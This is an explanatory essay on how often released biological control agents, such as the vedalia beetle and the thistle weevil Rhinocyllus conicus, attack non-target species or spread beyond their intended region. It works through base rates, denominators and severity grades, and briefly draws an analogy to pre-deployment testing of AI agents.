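# How often released agents exceed their intended reach: the biological control record and its lessons for testing AI agents

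## What is biological control, and what counts as exceeding an agent's intended reach?

Biological control is the use of living organisms to suppress pests and weeds. In its classical form, people find a natural enemy in the pest's or weed's home region and release it where the pest has invaded, hoping it will establish permanently and keep the pest down. People do this because, as Messing and Wright explain, almost all invasive species arrive without the predators, parasites and diseases that evolved alongside them, and so often multiply and spread fast. The practice is more than 150 years old, and Kenis, Hurley and colleagues (2017) count 6,158 introductions against insect pests alone up to 2010.

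A biological agent is an organism that people release for this purpose. The target is the species they release it to attack, and every other species is a non-target. Some biological agents have gone further than anyone intended, eating native plants or reaching countries that had not requested them. Estimating how often this happens requires a definition of "further than intended."

### The California release of 1888

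Cottony cushion scale is a sap-sucking insect from Australia that appeared on acacias in Menlo Park, California, around 1868. By 1886 it was devastating southern California's new citrus industry. Growers tried washes and cyanide fumigation without success, and many abandoned or burned their trees, according to UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale*, a history of the project. Charles Riley, the federal government's chief entomologist, believed that natural enemies kept the insect scarce in Australia. Congress would not pay for foreign travel, so Riley and his allies persuaded the State Department to spend $2,000 to send an entomologist, Albert Koebele, to Australia, officially for an exposition in Melbourne but actually to collect insects.

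Koebele came back with two useful insects. The first was a parasitic fly, *Cryptochaetum iceryae*, which the Adelaide entomologist Frazer Crawford had discovered; about 12,000 of Koebele's flies reached California alive. The second was a small red and black ladybird, the vedalia beetle (*Rodolia cardinalis*), which Koebele saw feeding on a scale insect in an Adelaide garden on October 15, 1888. Hoddle's *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos* gives the first three consignments as 28, 44 and 57 beetles. They went into a tent over a single infested citrus tree in Los Angeles. By April 1889 the scale on that tree was nearly gone, and one side of the tent was removed. Two months later, more than 10,000 beetles had gone out to over 200 growers. One grower, J. R. Dobbins, started with roughly 150 beetles in February and March and had given away 63,000 by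 July. At the end of that month he posted a notice that he had none left, because the scale had collapsed and the beetles with it. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 to 2,000 carloads in a year. The entire founding stock was 514 beetles, and the whole project cost less than $5,000.

The fly's history is less clear. Very few of Koebele's flies remained when the tent came open. Crawford had separately posted live flies to a Californian inspector, who released them near San Francisco before Koebele sailed, and UC Riverside thinks this earlier shipment probably founded the population that later dominated on the coast. So even in the best-known case, it is not certain which release produced the established population, which complicates any count of releases and their results.

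The same case shows why releases are hard to undo. A female vedalia beetle lays 150 to 190 eggs, an egg becomes an adult in 18 days at 25°C, and the beetle can produce 8 to 12 generations a year. It also spreads unaided, and within six months it had moved three quarters of a mile from the first orchard. The species had earlier reached Auckland, New Zealand, by chance, and cleared most of that district of scale within about two years. In the Galápagos, conservationists began releasing it in 2002, eventually on 11 islands, and researchers later found it on another island where nobody had released it.

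Released organisms sometimes die out, so *Managing Invasive Plants*, a training module on weed management, slightly overstates the case when it calls classical biological control irreversible. Cold winters often eliminate the vedalia beetle, and a related ladybird that established in California in the 1890s disappeared some years later when the vedalia beetle displaced it. But nobody can make this happen at will. Insecticides have disrupted the vedalia beetle in Californian orchards several times since the 1940s, and the scale insect it preys on has rebounded each time, yet the beetle still controls the scale there. The international plant-health standard, IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2025), describes the organisms it covers as "capable of self-replication".

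The vedalia beetle spread beyond the islands chosen for it, but it did little harm because it eats little besides its target. Hoddle describes it as a specialist whose prey probably all belong to one family of scale insects. In field observations and large cage studies in the Galápagos, it was not seen attacking other insects.

### What an agent can eat and what it does eat

A released agent is established once it survives and reproduces in its new region without further releases. The main question is then which species it will use as hosts, meaning species it feeds and develops on. Its fundamental host range is every species it can feed and develop on. Its field host range is every species it actually uses in nature, which is usually a shorter list.

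van Klinken and Edwards (2002), in *Is host-specificity of weed biological control agents likely to evolve rapidly*, put the difference down to where the limits come from. Genes set the fundamental range. The field range depends on surroundings as well: which plants grow within reach, how common they are, and whether something the agent prefers is growing next to them. An agent's field host range can therefore widen in a new country, or after a change in what people plant, while the agent itself stays exactly as it was.

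A moth that researchers proposed for use against oxeye daisy shows how widely an insect's fundamental and field host ranges can differ. *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* reports that larvae developed at least partly on 11 of 74 non-target species in no-choice tests, which offer the insect only the non-target plant. Researchers then gave the moths a choice between ten of those 11 species and other plants. The moths laid eggs on five of the ten in cages, but on only two in an open field, both ornamental daisies. The count of 11 is a generous estimate of the fundamental range, since it includes plants on which larvae developed only partly. The open-field result only approximates the field range, because an experimental plot contains only the plants that someone put there.

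### Four ways of exceeding intended reach

A biological control agent can attack species other than its target or spread beyond its intended region. It can also harm other species indirectly, through the food web. And it can change after release, so that it differs somewhat from the organism people tested. *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* gives nearly the same list, but its last item is broader and includes any changed relationship between the agent and a native species, particularly as the climate changes.

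**Attack on other species.** Non-target attack means that a released agent feeds on or parasitizes a species other than its target in the field. These attacks differ greatly in seriousness. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), a worldwide review of agents released against weeds, sorts them by how long they can last.

*Collateral damage* is brief feeding on unrelated species when an agent is very abundant and its target has run out. The agent cannot develop on these species, so the feeding stops within days or a couple of weeks. In Oregon, for example, *Galerucella* leaf beetles moved into residential areas and fed on roses.

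*Spillover* affects relatives of the target and lasts only while the target is nearby. A weevil released in Canada in 1997 to control the rangeland weed houndstongue also fed on a native relative, *Hackelia micrantha*, but the attack did not persist at sites without houndstongue.

*Sustained attack* comes from an agent population that can live on the non-target species alone. The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, released in North America against invasive thistles, also lives on native thistles.

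Classifying real cases this way takes judgement. Where information was limited, Hinz and colleagues treated an attack as sustained if the agent had colonised isolated stands of the non-target plant or had shown a broad diet before release. They counted attacks on native plants and on useful ones such as crops and ornamentals, but left out agents if the only other plants they attacked were invasive weeds closely related to the target. That is sensible if the concern is harm, but it means that whether an agent exceeded its intended reach depends partly on which plants people value. In New Zealand, the pod-mining moth *Cydia succedana* attacked exotic plants other than its target. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites this as an example of beneficial damage to weeds, while Hinz and colleagues list it as unpredicted non-target attack.

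An insect can also use a plant without reducing its numbers. It may chew leaves, destroy seeds or even kill individual plants while the population replaces its losses. In the Canadian case, the weevil fed on both houndstongue and its native relative, but population models indicated that it pushed only houndstongue below the rate at which it replaces itself. One good observation of an insect on a plant is enough to show use, but showing decline takes years of counts or a model built on them, and few studies of spillover have done either.

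The cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, is the standard example of an agent spreading to other regions. People released it on Caribbean islands in 1957 to control prickly pears that were native there. It later reached Florida, either unaided or on nursery plants, and now threatens native prickly pears, including a critically endangered one. The moth is eating what it was chosen to eat, but in the wrong place, so a test of its diet would not have caught the problem.

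**Harm through food webs.** An agent that eats only its target can still affect other species, most simply by becoming food. Gall flies released in the United States to control spotted knapweed became abundant without greatly reducing the weed, so they gave the animals that eat them a large new source of food. Those animals can then put more pressure on the other species they eat.

When a released agent turns up on a new plant, the cause may be a change in its genes or in its surroundings. Observers in the field cannot easily tell which. Van Klinken and Edwards found that the literature had often confused the two. One 1993 paper noted 20 "host shifts" by weed control agents without suggesting any genetic change, and later papers cited those cases as examples of rapid evolution.

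Van Klinken and Edwards reviewed the evidence and were left with one case in which anyone thought an agent had improved genetically on a non-target host. A leaf beetle released in California in 1946 against the weed *Hypericum perforatum* appeared on a related ornamental in 1975. Larvae from the ornamental survived better on it than larvae from the weed did. But the test used only 30 larvae, and the first attacks coincided with a rapid increase in roadside planting of the ornamental, so the beetles may just have encountered it more often.

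Insects can quickly change which of their existing hosts they prefer. In one American checkerspot butterfly, the share of females preferring an introduced weed to the ancestral host rose from under 10% to over 50% in eight years. But van Klinken and Edwards argue on theoretical grounds that selection is unlikely to add a wholly new host. Most of a released population lives and breeds on the target, where it does well, so there is rarely much pressure to get better at using a plant on which it does badly. If the plant is outside the fundamental range, the agent's fitness there starts at zero, and selection can't improve it until a helpful mutation appears. They put the yearly chance of any particular mutation at less than one in ten billion. They allow one exception, where a single deterrent chemical is all that protects a plant, since any of several mutations might then be enough. They knew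 of no case in which this had happened.

That review is from 2002, and evidence of evolution in released agents has grown since. *Climate‐Associated Genetic Variation in Native and Introduced Populations of Eustenopus villosus*, a study of a weevil released against yellow starthistle, cites work indicating that agents can evolve within decades as they expand into new environments. That kind of evolution affects where an agent can live more than what it can eat. Specialists still differ about diet, at least in emphasis. In Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?*, Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden argues that many insects facing starvation will evolve to eat a slightly different plant, while the biological control researcher George Heimpel knows of no record of an agent switching to something entirely new. Both can be right, since a close relative of the target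 may already be within the agent's fundamental range. Havens also points out that long-term monitoring is often lacking, which makes the absence of a record weaker evidence.

### Base rates, and what to divide by

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, used as a starting estimate for a new case. A regulator reviewing an application to release a beetle can start with how often previously released beetles attacked species they were not meant to attack, then adjust for how this one differs.

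People who build and test AI agents have a similar need. An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking many steps with software tools, such as editing files, browsing websites or sending messages, often with nobody approving each one. Before release, developers test the agent's abilities and behaviour in pre-deployment evaluations. They want to know how likely it is to go beyond its task once it is working among people and systems that the tests did not include. AI agents have only a few years of history, while biological control has records of releases going back more than a century, often with notes on what went wrong. Biological control agents also act without step-by-step direction after limited testing. This makes the comparison attractive, but using a rate from one field to estimate the rate in the other needs a separate argument.

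Any such rate depends heavily on its denominator. In an invented example, six beetle species are each released in five countries, for a total of 30 releases. Ten of these establish. In two of the ten, both involving the same species, someone later finds the beetle feeding on a native plant.

| Divide by | Cases of attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Species released | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Release events | 2 of 30 | 7% |
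| Established populations | 2 of 10 | 20% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per species estimates the chance that a newly chosen beetle will attack a non-target somewhere. It tends to rise as people send each species to more countries, because every release is another opportunity. The rate per release applies to one shipment to one country. It looks reassuring partly because it counts as safe the 20 releases in which the beetles died out before they could do lasting harm. The rate per established population applies to a beetle that has already taken hold. It can be much higher than the rate per release, since only about one attempt in three establishes a new natural enemy, according to an older count that Messing and Wright cite.

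The numerator needs the same care, because counting every plant an agent has nibbled gives a far larger number than counting populations in decline. For recorded attack of any severity on non-target plants, Hinz and colleagues get 13.1% when they divide by the number of species released against weeds and 8.0% when they divide by the number of releases. Neither figure excludes releases that failed to establish.

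## How often have released agents attacked species other than their target?

In the available records, about one in eight species released against weeds attacked plants other than their target in the field. Published estimates for insects released against other insects range from under 2% to over 22%, largely because researchers have followed up so few of those releases.

### The two catalogues

Calculating a rate requires a list of releases, and two catalogues provide one. The catalogue for weeds is *Biological Control of Weeds*, a world catalogue edited by Winston, Day, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2020). It dates from 1982 and is now an online database covering releases up to the end of 2020. Its main list covers agents that people deliberately brought into a new country. A second list covers native organisms that people moved within a country, and a third covers agents that turned up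 in countries where nobody had deliberately released them.

Each entry on the main list covers the first release of one agent against one weed in one country. A later release in the same country gets its own entry if it had a different target, came from a different source, took place five or more years later, or succeeded where an earlier one had failed. A "release" in this literature can therefore cover many separate shipments. For each entry, the editors note whether the agent established and, if it did, grade how common it became and how badly it damaged the weed.

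In *Biological control of weeds*, an analysis of the catalogue of the same name, Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018) count 1,555 releases of 468 agent species against 175 weeds in 90 countries through 2012. Beetles, moths and flies make up about 80% of the agents. The shrub *Lantana camara* alone had 44 agents released against it. The data have improved since the catalogue's early editions, which relied on individual practitioners whose evidence ranged from journal articles to unpublished observations. For the 2014 edition, the editors reworked the old entries using standard scales. The reference list grew from 1,084 items to 2,080.

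BIOCAT, compiled by the entomologist David Greathead and his wife Annette, is the equivalent database for insects released against other insects. Kenis and colleagues count 6,158 introductions in it up to 2010, involving 2,384 agent species and 588 pests in 148 countries. Each combination of agent, country and first year counts as one introduction, so Koebele's successive shipments of vedalia beetles to California would count once. The agent became established in 2,007 of the introductions (32.6%), compared with 63.2% of the weed releases.

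### Agents released against weeds

The rates of 13.1% per agent and 8.0% per release come from Hinz and colleagues, all three of whom help edit the weed catalogue. They looked for any report of non-target attack from the catalogue's releases up to 2008, using its own notes, theses, unpublished reports, correspondence with researchers and ten earlier reviews. They stopped at 2008 because it was the year of the latest release with a known attack, and they judged later releases too recent to include. This cutoff raises the per-agent rate only slightly, since 60 attackers out of the 468 agents released through 2012 would be 12.8%.

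Hinz and colleagues left out cases in which an insect fed on a plant only in a laboratory or an experimental plot. By their count, 60 of 457 agents attacked non-target plants, and 122 of 1,517 releases led to such attacks. Forty-two of the 60 agents, or 9.2% of all agents released, attacked native plants.

Some of the counting rules inflate these totals. When an agent had been released against four weeds in the same country, Hinz and colleagues usually could not tell which release had led to an attack, so they counted all four. In two cases, a pair of sibling species had been released together, and they counted both because nobody could tell which had done the damage. They also counted three agents without firm evidence that those agents were responsible. Dropping those three and one from each pair would leave at least 55 agents, or 12.0%. Unrecorded attacks are the main reason the totals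 could be too low, and they are especially likely for insects with broad diets released in the early decades.

One release can cause more than one kind of attack. Australia released the sap-sucking bug *Aconophora compressa* once, in 1995, and it caused collateral damage, spillover and sustained attack on different plants. Counting each kind of attack separately gives 132 cases. Half involved one or two non-target plant species, 31% involved three to six, and 19% involved more than six.

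Those extra plants were mostly relatives of the target: 76% were in the same family as the weed, and 45% were in the same genus. Of the 32 cases outside the family, 19 were collateral damage. The other 13 involved five insects with broad diets, released against lantana between 1902 and 1960 with little or no testing. When Hinz and colleagues sorted the attacks by type of plant, native plants accounted for 83 of 178 (47%), while crops, ornamentals and other exotic plants each accounted for between 13% and 16%.

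The numbers are too small to show much about whether some kinds of agent are safer than others. Among beetles, moths and flies, between 11% and 15% of species in each group attacked non-targets, compared with one of 29 fungi and none of ten mites. If mites had the same 13.1% rate as everything else, a group of ten would show no attacks about a quarter of the time. The result for fungi is slightly stronger evidence of a difference, since at that rate a group of 29 would include at most one attacker about one time in eleven. A statistical test across the main groups found no significant difference.

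Geography may matter more. Australia has released more than twice as many weed agents as Hawaii or South Africa, yet about the same number have attacked non-targets there. North America's rate of non-target attack is above average. Hinz and colleagues suggest this is because North America has more native plants closely related to the weeds it targets. Among releases that led to non-target attack, 87% in North America affected native plants, compared with 48% in Australia. They acknowledge that this cannot be the whole explanation, because Hawaii and New Zealand also have distinctive floras but do not share Australia's low rates. The gap between Australia and North America is also no longer statistically significant when they count releases instead of agents.

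### Turning the counts into base rates

Anyone who uses 13.1% as a starting estimate for the next weed agent needs to know how far chance alone could have shifted it. If the 457 agents are independent draws from the same process, the standard error is the square root of 0.131 × 0.869 ÷ 457, or 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points and a 95% interval of 10.0% to 16.2%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for proportions near zero, gives 10.3% to 16.5%.

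That interval understates the uncertainty. It does not account for attacks that nobody noticed, and the agents are not fully independent. The 44 species released against lantana often encountered the same neighbouring plants, so one susceptible plant could add several agents to the total.

The rate per release (8.0%) is lower than the rate per agent (13.1%) because agents averaged 3.32 releases each, while the 60 agents that attacked non-target species averaged 2.03 releases that led to attack. Multiplying 13.1% by 2.03 and dividing by 3.32 gives 8.0%.

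The same numbers suggest that attacks cluster in particular agents. If every release had an independent 8.0% chance of attack and every agent had the average number of releases, about 24% of agents would have attacked a non-target species, nearly twice the actual share. Part of the difference arises because some agents went to many countries and others to only one, and counting one attack against several releases adds a little more. These probably don't explain all of it, because an insect that can live on a weed's relatives in one country can often find similar relatives in the next.

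A regulator considering an agent with a good record in several countries where it was monitored should probably start with a base rate below 8%. If the agent has attacked non-target species elsewhere, the average is of little use and the regulator should start much higher. Hinz and colleagues suggest that rates may be low in Africa and Oceania because agents with good records were reused there, although thinner monitoring is another possible reason.

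The rates of attack on other species are higher when only established agents and releases are counted. Schwarzländer and colleagues report that 332 of 468 agents established at least once and that 982 of 1,555 releases established. Applying those proportions to the totals up to 2008 gives roughly 324 established agents and 958 established releases, which raises the rates to 18.5% of agents and 12.7% of releases. Their counts run four years past 2008, but this makes little difference. The rate per established agent stays between 18.1% and 18.7% whether all or none of the 11 agents added after 2008 established.

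| Weed agents, worldwide | Non-target attack | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents released | 60 of 457 | 13.1% | 10.3–16.5% |
| Agents released, attack on native plants only | 42 of 457 | 9.2% | 6.9–12.2% |
| Agents established (estimated) | 60 of about 324 | 18.5% | 14.7–23.1% |
| Releases | 122 of 1,517 | 8.0% | 6.8–9.5% |
| Releases that established (estimated) | 122 of about 958 | 12.7% | 10.8–15.0% |

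The intervals in the last two rows are the least trustworthy, because they treat repeated releases of one agent as independent. The two estimated rows also assume that every attack came from an agent that had established. An agent that fails to establish can still feed on a non-target species before it dies out, and if that happened often, the estimates are too high.

There is a way to check the figure for releases. The catalogue's editors grade abundance only for established agents, and Hinz and colleagues used those grades to ask whether common agents attack more often. Among 336 releases where the agent became highly abundant, 46 led to non-target attack. Among 316 with moderate or low abundance, 39 did. Together that is 85 of 652, or 13.0%, very close to the estimated 12.7%. As for their own question, abundance hardly mattered: the two rates are 13.7% and 12.3%. (The paper prints the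 second as 13.4%, which does not match its counts.)

### An earlier estimate for native plants

The choice of denominator also changes how these results compare with an older, much-cited one. In *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control*, Pemberton (2000) examined 117 organisms established in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them (12.8%), all insects, used native plants.

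Hinz and colleagues compare this with their own worldwide figure of 9.2%. They also repeated the analysis for Pemberton's three regions with releases up to 2008, and found 20 agents out of 211, or 9.5%. They suggest that the lower figure may be another sign of better testing. But Pemberton's 117 organisms had all established, while the 211 include agents that failed to establish. If about 71% of the 211 established, as agents did worldwide, the rate becomes 20 out of 150, or about 13%, and the improvement disappears. The worldwide rate also rises to 13% when only established agents are counted (42 out of about 324). Hinz and colleagues have other evidence that attack has become less common, but this comparison does not support that conclusion.

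Pemberton's more useful finding is that nearly all the native plants the insects used were close relatives of the target weeds. The 15 insects used 41 native species. Thirty-six of those belonged to the same genus as the target weed, and four more belonged to two closely allied genera. Only one insect, a lace bug released against lantana, used an unrelated native plant. Pemberton concludes that the way to protect native plants is to target weeds with few or no native relatives in the same genus and to choose agents with narrow diets.

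That gives a regulator a reason to expect a lower than average risk for a weed with no close native relatives and a higher one for a weed with many. Hinz and colleagues accept this principle but oppose a ban on releasing agents against weeds with many native relatives. Some of the most damaging weeds belong to the daisy, pea, cabbage and grass families, which have many native members, and for some of these weeds there may be no other workable control. They also note that biological agents have safely controlled some weeds with many native relatives.

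### Agents released against insects

Records are much poorer for insects released against other insects. Frank and McCoy (2007) note in *The risk of classical biological control in Florida* that until about the mid-1990s, regulators seldom if ever required host-range tests before such releases. This is one reason for the poor records, because without those tests researchers had no list of vulnerable species to check later.

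The animals are also harder to monitor than plants. Many of these agents are parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. A caterpillar with a parasitoid inside can look healthy until late in the process, so finding out what has attacked it usually means collecting it and rearing it until something emerges. There are also many species to collect, with an estimated 12,500 insect species in Florida alone.

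*Insect biological control and non-target effects* (Lynch 2001) describes a review of published and unpublished records that found some data on the agent's field host range for only 1.5% of introductions. Even if the review covered all 6,158 introductions in BIOCAT, that would be only about 92. The review extrapolated from the few cases with measurements to estimate that 10% or less of introductions changed the population of a non-target species, so the figure is closer to an informed guess than a measured rate.

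Estimates of the share of introductions with any non-target effect vary widely, partly because data are scarce. Frank and McCoy cite two reviews published in 2000. Lynch and Thomas put the share at 1.7%, while Stiling and Simberloff put it at 22.1%, 13 times as high. The lower figure is suspiciously close to the 1.5% of introductions that had any field data. If it was calculated from all introductions, thousands of unexamined releases were counted as harmless, and the figure mostly reflects how often people looked for effects.

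Frank and McCoy found virtually no documented non-target effects in Florida, so they used the low and high rates to estimate how many might have escaped notice. They worked back from 49 established agents to an estimate of about 179 introductions against insects there. The low rate implied that about four of these had non-target effects and the high rate about 50, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to release another agent.

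*The colonization of native phytophagous insects in North America by exotic parasitoids* (Hawkins and Marino, 1997) gives the firmest count, but for a narrower group. It covers 313 parasitoid species that people introduced into North America against pests with a full metamorphosis, such as moths, beetles and flies. This leaves out the parasitoids of aphids and scale insects. Host records included at least one native insect for 51 of the 313 species, or 16.3%. The 95% interval, 12.6% to 20.8%, overlaps with the one for weed agents, so the two groups may not differ much. A species counts even if only one parasitoid was reared from one native caterpillar.

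Not all of the 313 parasitoids established, but some that failed to establish still attacked non-target species. Frank and McCoy cite Hawkins and Marino for the finding that established agents were about twice as likely to affect non-targets as agents that failed. If a third of the 313 established, roughly the proportion in BIOCAT, the overall rate of 16.3% implies rates of about 24% for those that established and 12% for those that did not. If half established, the rates would be about 22% and 11%. Both estimates for established parasitoids are somewhat above the 18.5% for established weed agents, though the rates for both groups are rough and the parasitoid rate covers only native hosts.

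Hawkins and Marino also used six biological and ecological variables to try to predict which parasitoids would move onto native insects, but largely could not. They blamed poor data, which they did not expect to improve soon, and a real element of chance in which hosts parasitoids take up. They concluded that there were no rules of thumb. A regulator assessing a weed agent can adjust the average by looking at the weed's native relatives, but on this evidence, one assessing a parasitoid has little information beyond the average.

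## How severe was the damage?

Most recorded attacks on non-target plants caused no lasting decline in the plants' populations. Of 512 agents released against weeds, researchers have linked four to declines in other plants. Records for other kinds of biological control agent are less complete and include some much worse outcomes.

### Grading the damage

The figure of four comes from Suckling and Sforza, who graded damage on a five-step scale in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (2014). They adapted the scale from one that New Zealand's regulator uses to assess new organisms.

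| Grade | What happens to the non-target plant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional feeding; the agent rarely develops on it | A gorse moth on a species of broom |
| Minor | Seasonal feeding on fewer than half the plants, which recover | A St John's wort beetle on a Californian relative that is still common |
| Moderate | The agent sustains itself on the plant, and reproduction falls across the population | The weevil *Trichosirocalus horridus* on a native American thistle |
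| Major | Plants die, and the effect on the population is easy to detect | The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* on Platte thistle |
| Massive | Plants die before reproducing, and the population falls rapidly | The cactus moth on a rare Florida cactus |

The top grades also cover damage to habitats and ecosystems. Suckling and Sforza call an effect significant only if it is moderate or worse, because harm to the plant's population begins at the moderate grade.

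Of the 512 agents released, 43 have recorded attacks on non-target plants. The damage was minimal for 33 of them, minor for six, and moderate or worse for four. Those four are 0.8% of all agents released (95% interval 0.3% to 2.0%) and about 9% of the 43. Three are weevils that feed on thistles, and the fourth is the cactus moth. The plants that declined were all thistles or cacti. Effects on crops and ornamentals were all minimal, and no attack outside the target's own plant family is known to have reduced a population.

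Counting attacks instead of agents gives a similar result. Of the 140 attacks with enough information to grade, 11 were moderate or worse and the other 92% were minimal or minor. The paper's abstract gives this share as 91.6%, but that appears to be a slip, since 91.6% is the share of agents with no recorded attack (469 of 512).

Suckling and Sforza argue that few declines this serious could have gone unnoticed. This is more plausible for a common plant in a well-studied country than for a rare plant that nobody was counting.

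Hinz and colleagues classified their 132 cases by how long the attacks lasted. Of these, 14.4% were collateral damage, 43.9% were spillover and 32.6% were sustained attack. They could not classify the other 9%, mostly because they could not tell spillover from sustained attack. Sustained attack, the most worrying kind, followed 2.8% of all releases.

Eighteen agents caused these attacks, but Hinz and colleagues judged that only two could reduce a non-target population. That is 0.4% of the 457 agents they reviewed, half of Suckling and Sforza's figure. The two reviews still mostly agree about the facts. Both include the weevils *Rhinocyllus conicus* and *Larinus planus* (also called *Larinus carlinae*). Hinz and colleagues treat the cactus moth separately because it threatens a species in a region where nobody meant to release it. They also leave out *Trichosirocalus*, which Suckling and Sforza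 graded as moderate but thought they might have graded too high.

### The thistle weevil

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a Eurasian weevil that lays its eggs on thistle flower heads, where the larvae destroy developing seeds. It was introduced to North America in 1968 to control musk thistle (*Carduus nutans*) and other weedy European thistles. North America also has more than 90 native thistle species in the related genus *Cirsium*.

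Louda, Pemberton and colleagues (2003), in *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles’ Heel of Biological Control?*, describe the tests that the entomologist Helmut Zwölfer ran before the weevil was released. In the field in Europe, the weevil used seven of nine *Carduus* species and four of 17 *Cirsium* species. In no-choice tests, adults ate 12 of 16 European thistles. Given a choice, they preferred musk thistle leaves to those of nine of the 11 other thistles. Zwölfer also tested egg-laying and larval growth on four European thistles, two of them *Cirsium*. Larvae completed development on all four, although adults that emerged from *Cirsium* were 10% smaller than their parents from musk thistle.

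These tests included only one North American thistle. Adults accepted its leaves inconsistently, and nobody checked whether larvae could grow in its flower heads.

The tests therefore showed in advance that the weevil could live on *Cirsium*. Zwölfer still expected no major harm, because the weevil preferred *Carduus*, grew better on it, and would find native thistles only at low densities. Few people defended native thistles in the 1960s, and some ranchers also regarded damage to them as a bonus.

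The weevil appeared on native thistles soon after its release, and by 2001 it was using 22 species. In 1993 it reached Arapaho Prairie in the Nebraska Sand Hills, where researchers had been measuring individually numbered Platte thistles (*Cirsium canescens*) since 1990. They therefore had data from before the weevil arrived, which very few studies of non-target attack have.

Platte thistle is unusually vulnerable to insects that eat its seeds, because each plant flowers once and dies, it does not spread by its roots, and its seeds do not survive in the soil from year to year. In 1996, flower heads with weevils held about five viable seeds each, compared with about 35 in heads without them. The population in the study plots fell steadily after 1993. The highest count during the whole study was 529 plants, and the lowest was 56.

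Other things can make a plant decline, so Rose, Louda and Rees (2005), in *Demographic and evolutionary impacts of native and invasive insect herbivores*, built a model to separate the weevil's effect from that of native insects. It predicts how many plants of each size there will be next year:

n(y, t+1) = ∫ [p(x, y) + f(x, y)] n(x, t) dx

Here n(x, t) is the number of plants of size x in year t, p(x, y) is the chance that a plant of size x survives without flowering and grows to size y, and f(x, y) is the number of seedlings of size y that a plant of size x leaves behind. Once the mix of sizes settles, the population changes by a fixed factor λ each year. The population grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

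Without insects in its flower heads, Platte thistle had a λ of 1.38. Native insects alone lowered this to 1.05, so the plant was only just replacing itself before the weevil came. With the weevil, λ was below 1 in every year after 1995.

The same number of weevil eggs does less damage when the eggs are clumped on a few plants, and in the field they were very clumped. Rose and colleagues found that a plant's seed output falls by about 2% with each additional egg. If two similar plants get 50 eggs each, both produce about 37% of their normal seed. If one gets all 100 and the other none, they produce 14% and 100%, an average of 57%.

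In the model, the long-run population was about 600 plants with native insects alone. The weevil cut this by up to 95% if its eggs were spread evenly, and by up to 69% if they were clumped realistically. Rose and colleagues conclude that the weevil could drive Platte thistle extinct.

That is a projection from one prairie, and it assumes a constant rate of attack. Field observations suggested that attacks on Platte thistle were easing as the plant became scarce, while attacks on a later-flowering relative increased. Native thistles also differ in how they respond. A population of the rare *Cirsium ownbeyi*, farther west, remained stable through eight years of weevil damage to its flower heads.

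### Had the weevil changed?

One possible explanation for the damage was that the weevil had evolved a taste for native thistles. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, repeated the original kinds of test on Nebraskan weevils after about 28 generations in North America.

Researchers collected weevils from both musk thistle and Platte thistle and put them in 32 cages, each holding a branch of each plant. Weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%, and they laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle. The plant the weevils had come from made no difference. In a second experiment, with mesh bags over flower heads in the field, larvae were heavier on musk thistle after six weeks.

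The one hint of change was that larvae on Platte thistle grew better if their parents had also come from Platte thistle. But neither the parents' plant nor the plant the larvae grew up on made a significant difference to their adult weight.

The weevil still preferred musk thistle, as the original tests had correctly found. But musk thistle does not grow alongside Platte thistle in the Sand Hills prairie, so weevils that dispersed there had only native thistles to use. Arnett and Louda add that if an agent succeeds in making its target scarce, it may have to turn to plants it likes less.

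### A rarer thistle

Pitcher's thistle (*Cirsium pitcheri*) grows on the dunes of the Great Lakes, and the United States lists it as threatened. In *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant*, Louda, Rand and colleagues (2005) tried to predict what the weevil *Rhinocyllus* would do to it. In laboratory tests, the weevil showed no significant preference for musk thistle over Pitcher's thistle. In a garden, it found the Pitcher's thistle plants unaided and developed fully on them. The weevil's expected active season overlapped with 99% of the flower heads in a southern national park and 78% in a northern one.

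They then assumed that weevils would lay eggs on Pitcher's thistle at the rate seen on Platte thistle. In the model, the growth factor λ fell from 0.9897 to 0.8686. The time for the population to halve, ln 0.5 ÷ ln λ, therefore dropped from 66.9 years to 4.9. A 12% drop in λ shortens the halving time this much because the population was nearly replacing itself (λ = 1) to begin with.

The weevil later turned up on Pitcher's thistle at Indiana Dunes State Park. By then *Larinus planus* was already attacking the plant, and the Chicago Botanic Garden estimates that the weevils cut its seed output by about half. Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of a non-native biocontrol weevil, Larinus planus, and other emerging threats*, modelled the damage from *Larinus* alone in two populations that were already heading for extinction. *Larinus* lowered the population growth rate by 10% to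 12%, which shortened the expected time to extinction from 24 years to 13 in the Michigan population and from eight years to five in the Indiana one.

### Insects and larger animals

For insects released against other insects, Lynch and Thomas's rate of 1.7% came from 92 introductions with reported non-target effects. According to Louda and colleagues, 18 of the 92, or about 20%, had evidence of significant harm to non-target populations. That is roughly twice the share among weed agents that attacked non-target plants. The higher share may only mean that people were more likely to investigate and report the serious cases.

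The best-studied of these insects is *Compsilura concinnata*, a European parasitoid fly that attacks caterpillars. American releases against the gypsy moth and the browntail moth began in 1906 and continued until 1986. The gypsy moth has one generation a year and the fly has several, so the fly has to find caterpillars of other species for the rest of the season. People knew this at the time and thought it an advantage, since the fly could spread ahead of the gypsy moth and already be present when the moth arrived.

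From 1915, the US Department of Agriculture spent 15 years rearing more than 300,000 wild caterpillars to see what emerged. The fly attacked about two thirds of the 164 larger moth and butterfly species with good samples. Several native species of giant silk moth later declined in the northeastern United States.

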